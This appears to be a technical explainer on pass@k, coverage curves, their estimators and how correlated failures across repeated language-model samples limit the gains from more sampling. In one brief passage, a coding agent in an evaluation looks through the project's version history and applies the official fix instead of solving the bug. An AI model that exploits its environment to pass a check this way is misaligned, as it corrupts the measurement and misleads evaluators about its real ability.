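# Pass@k Coverage as a Measure of Diversity in Repeated Model Samples

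## What pass@k measures and how it is estimated

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers sampled from a language model is correct. Researchers use it where a computer can check the answers, mostly in programming and mathematics. They usually report its average over a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems. This average is also called coverage because it is the expected share of the problems that k samples will solve. A coverage curve plots coverage against k. The curve never falls as k grows, and people often interpret its rise as a sign that repeated samples find different solutions.

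*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) includes eight programs that Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI, wrote to check whether a number is prime. Three of the eight work. One of these tries every smaller number as a divisor, and another tries only the odd numbers up to the square root. Three of the five failures are identical and wrongly classify 1 as prime. So for this problem, a user who takes one program has perhaps a three-in-eight chance that it works, and a user who takes several has a better chance that at least one does.

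The programs differ because the model generates each one by random sampling. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary and drawing the next one from that distribution. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the probability is spread. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that at temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so every try gives the same output. Higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more probable, and two runs on the same prompt may then differ in a variable name or in the whole algorithm.

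Pass@k also requires a verifier to check the answers, such as a test suite for a program, a proof checker for a formal proof, or an answer key for an arithmetic problem. In the definition of pass@k, "correct" means only "accepted by the verifier". For Codex, the verifier was unit tests (small checks that run a program on known inputs), averaging 7.7 per problem.

### From a search budget to pass@k

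The practice of counting a problem as solved when any of several attempts succeeds predates Codex. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) translated pseudocode into C++ programs. Its model generated up to 100 translations of each line, and a search procedure combined these into whole programs, starting with the most probable combination. Each trial compiled one program and ran it on public test cases. When the search ended, the system submitted a single program, which also had to pass hidden tests. The main measure, "success rate at B", was the share of cases in which the submitted program passed both sets of tests within a budget of B trials. It reached 44.7% with 100 trials, compared with 25.6% for the top translation alone.

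Chen and colleagues credit pass@k to Kulal and colleagues, who did not use the name and measured something slightly different. Their search worked down a ranked list without repeats instead of drawing at random, and in the better versions a compiler error in one trial guided the choice of the next. In the Codex paper, the k tries are separate samples from the same model on the same prompt, and a problem counts as solved if any of them passes its tests. On HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems released with the paper, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. Chen and colleagues describe figures like the second as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests in advance pick the best sample.

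### The formula for one problem and for a benchmark

Let p be the success rate: the chance that a single sample solves a given problem, for one model, prompt and decoding setting. If the samples are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Chen and colleagues give the largest Codex model's success rate, p, on three HumanEval problems. It is 0.9 for adding one to every number in a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for decoding a string in which every group of three characters has been rotated. The formula converts these rates into the following values.

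| Success rate p | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.17 | 0.170 | 0.845 | 1.000 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.394 |
| Average of the three | 0.358 | 0.631 | 0.798 |

The bottom row is the coverage of a three-problem benchmark, found by computing pass@k for each problem and then averaging. Averaging the success rates first gives 0.358, and putting that into the formula gives a pass@10 of 0.988, while the true coverage is 0.631. That calculation treats the benchmark as three copies of one middling problem, but each problem gets its own ten samples, and the nine or so successes on the easy one don't help solve the hard one. Averaging first always overestimates coverage unless all the problems have the same p, because 1 − (1 − p)^k bends downward as p grows, so the average of its values never exceeds its value at the average p. *Emergent retokenization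 symmetry in large language models* (2026) sets out the correct order for real data, which is to compute pass@k for each task and then take the mean.

The similarly named pass^k is the probability that all k samples succeed, which is p^k. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) distinguish pass@k, which measures whether a task can be solved with retries, from pass^k, which measures whether success is reproducible. The two can differ greatly. At p = 0.17, ten samples contain at least one success 84% of the time, but all ten succeed only about twice in a hundred million.

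### Estimating pass@k from n samples

Nobody knows p, so it has to come from data. The obvious method is to draw k samples for each problem and record whether any of them passed. This is right on average but noisy, because each problem contributes only a 0 or a 1. Chen and colleagues instead draw n samples, with n at least as large as k (they used 200 samples for k up to 100), count the c correct ones, and ask what share of all possible groups of k samples contains a success. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are C(n, k) groups in all, and C(n − c, k) of them consist only of failures. The estimate for one problem is therefore

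1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

with the second term equal to zero when there are fewer than k failures to choose from.

If two of ten samples are correct and k = 5, there are 252 possible groups of five, and 56 of them contain only failures. The estimate is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 0.778. For larger n, the binomial coefficients become too big to compute safely, so the code that Chen and colleagues published multiplies simple factors instead. In this example, the product is (1 − 5/9) × (1 − 5/10) = 2/9, which equals 56/252, the chance that a random group of five contains neither correct sample.

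This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated evaluations. Any five of the ten positions, chosen before looking at the results, hold five independent samples, so the chance that they include a success is exactly 1 − (1 − p)^5. The estimate is the average over all 252 such groups, and averaging quantities that have the same expected value leaves that value unchanged, even when the groups overlap. Chen and colleagues prove the same result by summing over the binomial distribution of c.

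Putting the observed rate c/n into the formula in place of p underestimates pass@5 on average. It amounts to drawing five times from the ten stored samples and putting each one back, so the same failure can come up twice. With two successes in ten, this plug-in value is 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.672, while the estimator based on groups gives 0.778. If p is 0.2, then 0.672 is the true answer, but the number of successes varies from one set of ten samples to another. One success gives a plug-in value of 0.410, which is 0.262 too low, and three give 0.832, which is only 0.160 too high. These errors don't cancel because the curve of pass@5 against p bends downward, which is also why pooling overshot. Over all the counts that p = 0.2 can produce, the plug-in value averages 0.594, and the estimator based on groups averages 0.672.

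The bias shrinks as n grows, so a model can seem to improve merely because someone drew more samples from it. Chen and colleagues found that some bias remained even when n was more than five times k.

Extra samples also make the unbiased estimator less noisy. In the example with p = 0.2 and k = 5, the standard deviation of the estimate for one problem is 0.47 with five samples and 0.29 with ten. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) works out the worst case over all values of p and recommends an n of two to four times k.

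### When the estimator applies

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) states the usual assumption that samples on one problem are independent draws with the same success rate. Unbiasedness requires less, because the argument about groups of five needs only that the samples be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would change none of the probabilities. Suppose a system first writes one plan at random and then samples n answers that all follow it. The answers are correlated but still exchangeable, so every group of k has the same chance of containing a success, and the estimator is unbiased for that chance. That chance is for k answers that share a plan, and the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, with p averaged over the possible plans, no longer gives it.

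Exchangeability fails when each sample has its own role, for example when one prompt asks for a proof by induction and another for a counterexample. In *Pdb or Not to Be*, Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026) compared two coding agents on 500 real software bugs. One agent could run any shell command, and the other had an interactive debugger instead of the shell. They had three runs of each agent and wanted the chance that at least one run in a mixed pair, with one run from each agent, would fix a bug. If the shell agent succeeds on all three runs and the debugger agent on none, every mixed pair contains a success. Pooling the six runs and applying the ordinary formula gives only 1 − 3/15 = 0.8, because it also counts the three pairs made up of two debugger runs. Their estimator, pass_X@k, subtracts the product of the two agents' observed failure rates from one, which gives the correct value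 of 1. Judging by single runs, the debugger agent seemed to fix bugs that the shell agent missed, but when mixed pairs were estimated this way, two shell runs solved more bugs than one run of each agent for both models they tried.

A cruder mistake is to count test cases as attempts. Jiang and colleagues give an example of two agents that submit one program each. The first passes 4 of its 10 unit tests and the second passes 2 of its 5. Setting n to the number of tests and c to the number passed gives a "pass@5" of 0.976 for the first and 1.000 for the second, though both programs failed and pass@5 cannot be estimated from a single attempt. All the tests of a program together determine one result, so n has to count separate attempts. In a simulated benchmark, the mistake raised scores by 0.85 to 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. Jiang and colleagues call it current practice, but a simulation can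 only show how much the mistake raises scores, and they offer less evidence of how common it is.

### What n samples cannot show

If none of the n samples is correct, the estimate is zero for every k up to n, though the true success rate p may well be above zero. A problem with p = 3/n has about a 5% chance of producing no success in n samples, so by the usual 95% standard, n failures rule out only success rates above roughly 3/n. With 200 samples that limit is 0.015, and a problem at the limit has a true pass@100 of about 0.78 but an estimated pass@100 of zero. The standard error does not reflect this uncertainty either. Milletarì and Kundu derive an exact formula for the standard error, but the formula contains p, and substituting the observed rate of zero gives a standard error of zero.

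This does not bias the benchmark average, since problems with unluckily few successes balance others with luckily many. It does undermine claims about single problems, especially the claim that a model "cannot" solve one. Singh and Singh reanalysed a public set of 10,000 samples per problem from the model Llama-3-70B-Instruct. On CodeContests, a benchmark of competition programming, 87 of the 140 problems had no successes. If those zeros are taken at face value, coverage at k = 1,000 is 28.7%. With a standard statistical correction, which adds half a success and half a failure to every count, it is 32.2%. The first figure is the better estimate of the average because, with this many samples, it is very close to the result of the unbiased estimator, which applies here since k is well below n. Most of the correction's extra 3.5 points come from assigning each of the 87 unsolved problems a pass@1,000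 of about 5%. That value could still be true for any one of them, since 10,000 failures rule out only success rates above roughly 0.0003, which corresponds to a pass@1,000 of about 26%.

The estimator is undefined when k is larger than n, and extrapolating to such k requires assumptions about how success rates are distributed across problems. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) builds models for this extrapolation but still recommends the direct estimator whenever n is at least k.

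### Reporting pass@k, with an error bar

A reader can interpret a pass@k figure only if the report states n and k, the temperature, the limit on tokens per answer, the verifier and the number of problems. Singh and Singh call the success rate "operational" because changing the token limit, the rule for extracting the final answer, or the scorer changes the quantity being measured. For example, an answer cut short by the token limit counts as a failure, just as a wrong answer does. Temperature also affects the result, and the best setting depends on k. The report should also give the exact prompt. Jiang and colleagues tested one model with two system prompts that differed only in the agent's name, and it scored 0.988 with one and 0.793 with the other at k = 5, though the test had only ten problems, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

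The verifier includes the environment the model works in. In an early run by Magnuson and colleagues, the shell agent searched the project's version history, found the official fix and applied it. The researchers then removed the history from every workspace. Otherwise, coverage would have partly measured the agent's ability to find the existing fix.

Miller (2024) argued in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that every benchmark score should have an error bar. For coverage, the error bar should be based on the number of problems rather than the number of samples, because samples on one problem share its difficulty. Drawing 100 more of them gives a lot of information about that problem but none about how the model would do on others. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 problems with 20 runs each and computed the standard error of the average success rate in two ways. Treating all 400 runs as independent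 gave 0.025, while grouping them by problem gave 0.073, nearly three times as much.

The simplest correct way to calculate the standard error of coverage is to compute the pass@k estimate for each problem, take the standard deviation of these estimates across problems, and divide by the square root of the number of problems. The spread between the estimates already includes the noise from finite sampling, so it needs no separate correction. The bootstrap is an alternative that does not assume a normal distribution. It draws a new benchmark of the same size from the original with replacement, so some problems can appear more than once and others not at all, and then recomputes coverage. After thousands of repetitions, the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results is a 95% interval. All of a problem's samples must be kept together when it is drawn, as in *PersistBench* (2026).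 *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) uses 10,000 such resamples on groups of 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

Both methods treat the problems as a random draw from a larger population, which a hand-picked benchmark may not be. Someone who cares only about these particular problems can leave out the error from sampling problems, and the remaining error shrinks towards zero as n grows. For any wider claim, small benchmarks give wide intervals. If coverage is 60% on 30 problems and nearly every problem has an estimate close to 0 or 1, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, however many samples are drawn. Tironi and colleagues got 95% intervals 25 to 30 points wide on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, using five samples per problem and a fitted model to extrapolate to k = 60. A comparison of two models on the same problems needs an error bar on the difference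 between them, which *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) computes by pairing the results on each problem.

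## What it means for samples to share errors

Two samples drawn separately from the same prompt cannot influence each other, so they are independent once the problem is fixed. They become dependent when the problem is picked at random, so across a benchmark, samples on the same problem fail together much more often than the model's average accuracy would suggest.

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) studied for NASA whether programs written by separate teams would fail independently. In their example, two coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. Someone who picks the condition at random and tosses both coins gets tails from each coin half the time, but gets two tails with probability (0.16 + 0.36)/2 = 0.26, not the 0.25 expected if the tosses were independent. The extra 0.01 is the variance of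 the tails probability across the two conditions.

Samples from a language model can be independent on each problem and still be correlated across problems. If one sample fails, the problem is probably hard, so the next sample will probably fail too. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) restates this result for programs. Versions developed independently fail independently on a fixed input but not on a random one. This kind of correlation is called shared difficulty. Within-problem dependence is the correlation that remains once the problem and its success rate are fixed, and it requires a link between the samples, such as a common plan.

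### A benchmark with two approaches

Suppose half the problems in a benchmark can be solved only with algebra and the other half only with geometry, and that the right approach always works. Suppose also that samples come in sessions, which are batches that share whatever choices the system made at the start. The table compares three models that differ only in how they choose an approach.

| How the model chooses | pass@1 | pass@5 in one session | pass@5 with a fresh session per sample |
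|---|---|---|---|
| Afresh for every sample | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Always algebra | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Once per session, then keeps it | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

The model that makes a new choice for each sample has a success rate of 0.5 on every problem, so five samples all fail with probability 0.5^5, or about 0.03. The algebra-only model has a success rate of 1 on half the problems and 0 on the other half, so more samples never help it, entirely because of shared difficulty. The model that chooses once per session has a success rate of 0.5 on every problem when averaged over sessions, so no problem is harder for it than any other. Its samples agree because they share a choice, which is within-problem dependence.

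The last two models look the same in the log of a single session. On each problem, either every sample is right or every sample is wrong, and pass@k stays at 0.5 for every k. Distinguishing them requires new sessions, in which the algebra-only model will fail on the same problems again, while the other model will solve about half of the problems it failed before.

In *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025) built a real task much like this one from the number game Countdown, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A model can search depth-first, following one line of play before backing up, or breadth-first, comparing the options at each step. With pruning and a limited budget, some problems are practically solvable by only one of the two searches. Models trained on examples of both tended to use mostly one search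 on any given problem. Even with balanced training data, they used one search far more than the other on many problems.

Wu and colleagues reasonably describe such models as repeating the same mistakes, but the samples are still independent given the problem. The preference for one search is fixed for a given model and problem, so it simply lowers the success rate on problems where the model prefers the wrong search. These models resemble the algebra-only model more than the one that chooses once per session.

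### The shortfall from Jensen's inequality

Let s be the mean accuracy, meaning the average of the success rate p over the benchmark. Putting s into the formula for a single problem gives 1 − (1 − s)^k, which overestimated coverage on the three HumanEval problems. A tangent line shows that this value can never be too low. For k of two or more, the chance that all k samples fail, (1 − p)^k, bends upward as p varies, so it lies on or above its tangent at p = s:

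(1 − p)^k ≥ (1 − s)^k − k(1 − s)^(k−1) (p − s).

Now average both sides over the problems. The average of p − s is zero, so the last term disappears. The average failure probability is therefore at least (1 − s)^k, and

coverage ≤ 1 − (1 − s)^k.

This is a case of Jensen's inequality. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) call the gap a "correlation tax" and show that spreading the success rates further apart around the same mean can only widen it. The name could suggest that the samples on a problem must influence one another, but shared difficulty is enough to produce the gap.

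With two samples, the average of (1 − p)² is (1 − s)² + Var(p), so pass@2 is lower than 1 − (1 − s)² by exactly the variance of the success rate, the same quantity as in the coin example. For the algebra-only model, that variance is 0.25, and pass@2 is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

The argument also works for sessions if p is the success rate within one session instead of the long-run rate. The model that chooses once per session has a session rate of 0 or 1 on any problem, so its shortfall is the same 0.25. We therefore cannot tell from the size of the shortfall which kind of correlation caused it.

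### Intraclass correlation and its two parts

To put the correlation on a fixed scale, write 1 for a correct sample and 0 for a wrong one. On a randomly chosen problem, each sample has mean s and variance s(1 − s). Two samples on the same problem both succeed with probability p², so their covariance is the average of p² minus s², which is Var(p). *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) proves the general rule: if draws are independent given a hidden rate, their covariance equals the variance of that rate. Dividing by the variance of a single sample gives the intraclass correlation,

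ρ = Var(p) / [s(1 − s)].

The correlation ρ is 0 when every problem has the same success rate, and 1 when the model always solves some problems and never solves the rest. The gain from a second sample, pass@2 minus pass@1, is (1 − ρ)s(1 − s), where s is the mean success rate across problems. So ρ is the share of the second sample's benefit that correlation removes.

With more than two samples, s and ρ no longer determine coverage. For example, one benchmark could have p = 0.25 on half its problems and p = 0.75 on the other half, while another has p = 0 on an eighth, p = 1 on an eighth and p = 0.5 on the rest. Both have s = 0.5, ρ = 0.25 and a pass@2 of 0.69. At k = 10, coverage is 0.97 on the first benchmark and 0.87 on the second, where it can never exceed 0.875 because an eighth of the problems have p = 0. Eckhardt and Lee doubted in 1985 that a single correlation coefficient could capture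 how programs fail together, so they worked with the whole distribution of difficulty.

To separate the two sources of correlation, let q be the success rate on a problem within one session, and let p be the average of q over sessions. The variance of q then has two parts, the variance of p between problems and the average variance of q between sessions on the same problem. Divide the between-problem part by s(1 − s) and call the result ρ_b. For the within-problem correlation ρ_w, divide the between-session part by the average of p(1 − p), which is the variance left over once the problem is known. That average equals s(1 − s)(1 − ρ_b), and so

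ρ = ρ_b + (1 − ρ_b)ρ_w.

The algebra-only model has ρ_b = 1, so no variation remains for ρ_w to measure. The model that chooses once per session has ρ_b = 0 and ρ_w = 1. Both have ρ = 1, so one session's log is not enough to tell them apart.

Bay and Yearick estimated the between-problem part from public logs with 10,000 independent samples per problem. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH contains competition problems.

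| Benchmark and model | Mean accuracy s | ρ_b | Coverage at k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.77 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.93 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.98 |

For the smaller model on MATH, these figures imply a pass@2 of 0.37, whereas the formula with a single success rate would give 0.47. Because both samples tend to fail on the same hard problems, the second sample increases coverage by about half as much as the formula predicts.

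Bay and Yearick estimated the within-problem part, ρ_w, from a log of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 500 MATH problems, with five sessions of 256 samples each. They measured how much each problem's success rate varied between sessions and subtracted the variation that chance alone would produce. The resulting estimate is about 0.0007, with a 95% interval from 0.0005 to 0.0009. With this log's ρ_b of 0.402, the formula predicts a total correlation of 0.402, compared with 0.401 computed directly from the pooled samples.

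The name "dependent-draw log" is confusing because the log shows almost no dependence. This is unsurprising, since each session was just another run of the same model on the same prompt at the same temperature, and nothing chosen at the start constrained later samples. The result confirms that ordinary repeated sampling works as the theory assumes, but it comes from one small model at one setting and does not carry over to systems whose samples share a plan.

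The total falls in a similar range for agents. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents up to 64 times per question and found intraclass correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, whose questions require tools and several steps, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, where the agent must combine facts from several documents. The lowest value came from GPT-4o with web search on GAIA's hardest level, where it answered 6.6% of the questions correctly. Mustahsan and colleagues treat a low value as a sign of unreliability, which makes sense for someone who runs the agent once. At a given accuracy, however, a low value is better for coverage, because the agent is more likely to succeed on the next run at a question it has failed.

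Interpreting an intraclass correlation requires knowing what the groups are. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) groups runs of a single task by the agent's configuration, so a high value means the configurations really differ. Pooling several tasks would inflate that value, because differences between tasks would count as differences between configurations.

### The effective number of samples

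The intraclass correlation also measures how much precision a benchmark score loses because samples on one problem share its difficulty. Survey statisticians use the same calculation when they interview several people from one household. The variance of the fraction correct among n samples on a randomly chosen problem is

s(1 − s)[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n,

because the n separate variances each contribute s(1 − s), and the n(n − 1) covariances each contribute ρs(1 − s). This is the variance that a smaller number of unrelated samples would have. The effective number of samples is therefore

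n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

which can never exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, ten samples count as 1.8, a hundred count as 1.98, and ten thousand count as 2. A million samples spread over 100 problems then estimate benchmark accuracy about as precisely as one sample on each of 200 problems. Bay and Yearick calculate that someone who treats 256 samples per problem as independent in this situation will report a confidence interval about eleven times too narrow. The simulation by Milletarì and Kundu, in which the naive standard error was nearly three times too small with 20 runs per problem, corresponds to a ρ of about 0.4.

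The practical advice is to use more problems rather than more samples per problem. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 total runs, where the variance between problems is five times the variance within them. Running 100 problems four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 problems 40 times each.

Bay and Yearick state that the limit applies to estimating benchmark accuracy and not to coverage, though a phrase like "ten thousand samples are worth two" is easy to quote without that condition. In the table above, the smaller Llama model has a 1/ρ of 2.1 on MATH. If its ten thousand samples were equivalent to 2.1 independent ones with a success rate of 0.27, coverage would be about 0.48, but it is 0.98.

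The two quantities behave differently because an average requires many samples to represent the whole benchmark, while coverage requires only one success per problem. Suppose half the problems have a success rate of 0.99 and half have 0.01. Then ρ is 0.96, and any number of samples per problem is worth at most 1.04 independent samples for estimating the mean. Coverage still rises from 0.50 with one sample to 0.82 with a hundred and above 0.99 with a thousand. A high ρ does not by itself cap coverage, though problems with a success rate of zero can.

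Even for measuring accuracy, the 1/ρ limit applies only to one model's score over a wider population of problems. It does not apply to estimating how hard a particular problem is from many samples, and it is weaker for comparing two models on the same problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the noise in a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from random answers. Much of the question noise cancels in the difference between two models' scores because the same questions are hard for both. The noise from random answers is then usually the larger part, so more samples per question help.

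The limit matters most when the samples are repeated attempts to judge the same thing. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each answer in a test set ten times and found intraclass correlations from 0.50 to 0.93, which made ten ratings worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. A judge that misreads an answer once will tend to misread it again, and averaging doesn't remove a repeated mistake. Using different judges helps only to a limited extent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judge models from seven families had an average error correlation of about 0.39, which makes them worth roughly two independent judges. Some of that correlation may again come from shared difficulty, since an ambiguous item can mislead all nine without any link between them.

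### What flat and steep curves imply

If samples are independent given the problem, pass@k on that problem depends only on the success rate p and on k, not on whether the wrong answers repeat or how many methods lead to the right ones. Two models with the same success rate on every problem therefore have the same coverage curve, however different their outputs look.

So a flat curve does not show that the samples are similar. If the algebra-only model gave a new wrong answer every time it tried a geometry problem, its answers would be highly varied, but its curve would still be flat at 0.5. Something like this happens with real models. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) kept the first 75% of a wrong solution to a competition problem and had the model rewrite the rest. The new ending typically followed a similar flawed line of reasoning and sometimes arrived at a different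 wrong answer. Two attempts like that would count as diverse by their answers, even though their reasoning is nearly the same. Coverage is unaffected either way, because both attempts failed.

A steep curve also doesn't show that the samples differ. A model might have one general method that would solve every problem in the benchmark, except that an arithmetic slip spoils each attempt with probability 0.5. Its pass@1 is 0.5 and its pass@5 is 0.97, the same as for the model that chooses between algebra and geometry afresh each time. But all of its samples follow the same plan, and the correct ones might be identical word for word.

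Repeated answers don't prove that samples are dependent, because independent draws also repeat whenever the model favours certain answers. In the five-session log, Bay and Yearick found that the 256 answers to a typical problem amounted to about thirteen effective answers, meaning that two random samples agreed about one time in thirteen. Coverage on this log still rose to 0.88.

To find out whether errors repeat, we need to look at the wrong answers themselves, and summary statistics can mislead. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) proposes "error-incoherence", the share of a model's error that varies from sample to sample rather than consistently favoring a wrong answer. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out that, for sampled answers, this measure is close to 1 whenever the most common answer is correct, because it attributes nearly all the error to variation. A model that is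 right eight times out of nine then gets about the same score as one that is right four times out of nine and splits its other five answers between two wrong options.

### Programs that fail the same tests

Some experiments with generated code seem to contradict the finding that ordinary samples are almost independent. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and compared which tests each pair of programs failed. If two programs each fail 3 of 10 tests, they would share 0.9 failures on average by chance. An average of 65.9% of pairs on ordinary inputs and 71.8% on edge cases shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. Failures overlapped the most between programs from the same model, and changing the prompting strategy made almost no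 difference.

These correlations, however, are across the tests within a problem, and some tests are harder than others. Nogueira and colleagues recognise this and analyse edge cases separately, but difficulty must still vary within each category. Eckhardt and Lee proved that such variation makes failures correlate even between programs written with no contact. Under pass@k, a program must pass every test to count as correct, so two programs' overall results are not dependent just because they fail the same tests.

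Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, traced shared failures to their causes. They repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote software for a missile-launch decision, but had coding agents write the programs, in three languages. They then ran a million random inputs through the 48 programs that passed an initial screen. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

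Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they computed the circle passing through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle containing them. The specification made this mistake easy to make, and many agents made it without copying one another, though similar training data may have contributed. The inputs that expose the mistake are hard inputs for this population of agents. Even with this overlap, taking a majority vote among three programs cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131.

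### Where samples really depend on each other

Within-problem dependence appears when a system makes a random choice once and several samples share it, most clearly when that choice is a plan. In *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) took 75 programming problems that GPT-4o-mini solved on some attempts but not all. They had the model write five short solution sketches for each problem, then sampled 25 programs from each sketch. Solve rates for individual sketches tended to be closer to 0% or 100% than solve rates for whole problems. Programs for the same problem therefore tend to succeed or fail together when they share a sketch. Wang and colleagues report this shift in the distribution of solve rates but do not convert it into a value of ρ_w.

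The effect on coverage could be large. Suppose that 30% of sketches are good, that a good sketch always leads to a correct program, and that a bad one never does. The single-sample success rate is then 0.30 whether or not samples share a sketch, but pass@5 is 0.30 for five programs from one sketch and 0.83 for five programs from five separate sketches. Writing a new sketch for every sample restores independence. Deliberately assigning different approaches to different samples can raise coverage further, because their failures may then be negatively correlated. In the two-approach benchmark, for example, one algebra sample and one geometry sample together solve every problem.

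A shared beginning can have the same effect as a shared plan. Some search methods write part of an answer and then sample several continuations from it. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that when a model's first reasoning step is wrong, its final answer is likely to be wrong too, so continuations of a bad first step should often fail together. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) sampled new continuations from the last valid step before an error. On some problems every new continuation failed, but on others at least one reached a correct answer.

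How much of the answer the samples share should also matter. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) measures how accuracy declines as samples share more of a wrong response. For each of 131 mathematics questions, it cuts a wrong response at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length, and samples 32 continuations from each cut. Estimating ρ_w would also require cutting correct responses in the same way and mixing the two in the proportions in which the model produces them.

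Errors from shared context are harder to classify. If a system retrieves documents and then samples twenty answers, a misleading document can make all twenty wrong. If the system would retrieve the same document every time, the document is effectively part of the prompt, and the failures come from shared difficulty. If another run would retrieve a different document, the failures come from within-problem dependence, and that run may succeed.

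Agents that read each other's work have the most direct link, but measurements of ρ_w for them seem to be lacking. The nearest theory is Popov and Littlewood's model of programs that developers debug against a randomly chosen set of tests. Suppose two programs go through the same set, and let f be the probability that a program debugged with that set still fails on a particular input. Both then fail with probability f². Averaged over possible test sets, this exceeds the square of the average f by the variance of f. Shared testing can therefore make the programs' remaining failures dependent even on a fixed input, while also making each program more reliable. Sharing feedback could likewise raise each agent's success rate but reduce the benefit of running several. To measure this trade-off, researchers would have to rerun the whole group from the start many times, because all the answers from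 one conversation belong to a single session.

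## Why coverage on a benchmark rises slowly

Repeated sampling quickly raises the chance of solving a single problem. If each sample succeeds with probability p, all k samples fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so every extra sample multiplies the chance of failure by 1 − p. When p is 0.1, that chance is 0.35 after ten samples and 0.00003 after a hundred. Average coverage on a benchmark rises far more slowly. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Monkeys* that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9% of a set of MATH problems with 100 samples each and 98.4% with 10,000, so a hundred times as many samples cut the share of unsolved problems by a factor of only about eleven.

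### Coverage up to 10,000 samples

Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 independent samples per problem from two Llama-3 models on four sets of 128 to 140 problems, taken from GSM8K, MATH, CodeContests and MiniF2F-MATH. The MiniF2F-MATH problems require formal proofs that the proof checker Lean accepts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, they ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct as an agent and stopped at 250 attempts per issue to save money. The agent's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt.

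Some of the steepest rises in coverage came from small models. Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, and Pythia-160M from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, though some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses. All eight Pythia models still had zero coverage on CodeContests after 10,000 samples per problem.

To describe the curves, Brown and colleagues modelled the logarithm of coverage c as a power of k, which gives

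c ≈ exp(ak^b),

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to each curve. As k grows, ak^b shrinks towards zero and c approaches 1. Once c is close to 1, its logarithm is close to −(1 − c), so the share of unsolved problems falls roughly in proportion to k^b. This is a power law, and it is much slower than the exponential fall on each problem.

The formula fits most of the curves well, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH is a clear exception. The formula also cannot describe any curve that levels off below 1, or the zero coverage of the Pythia models on CodeContests, since exp(ak^b) is never zero.

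### Newer models on harder benchmarks

Those scores are from 2024, and the best current models often solve coding tasks on the first attempt. Frontier models solve about 99% of 642 tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), so repeated sampling can add almost nothing. Coverage still rises with k on harder benchmarks. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) has coding agents build on their own code over several steps, *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) tests scientific thinking, and *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) contains research-level mathematics questions.

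| Benchmark | Model | One sample | k samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Multi-step SWE* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 31.9% (k = 4) |
| *Multi-step SWE* | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 24.6% (k = 4) |
| *Multi-step SWE* | Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 27.5% (k = 4) |
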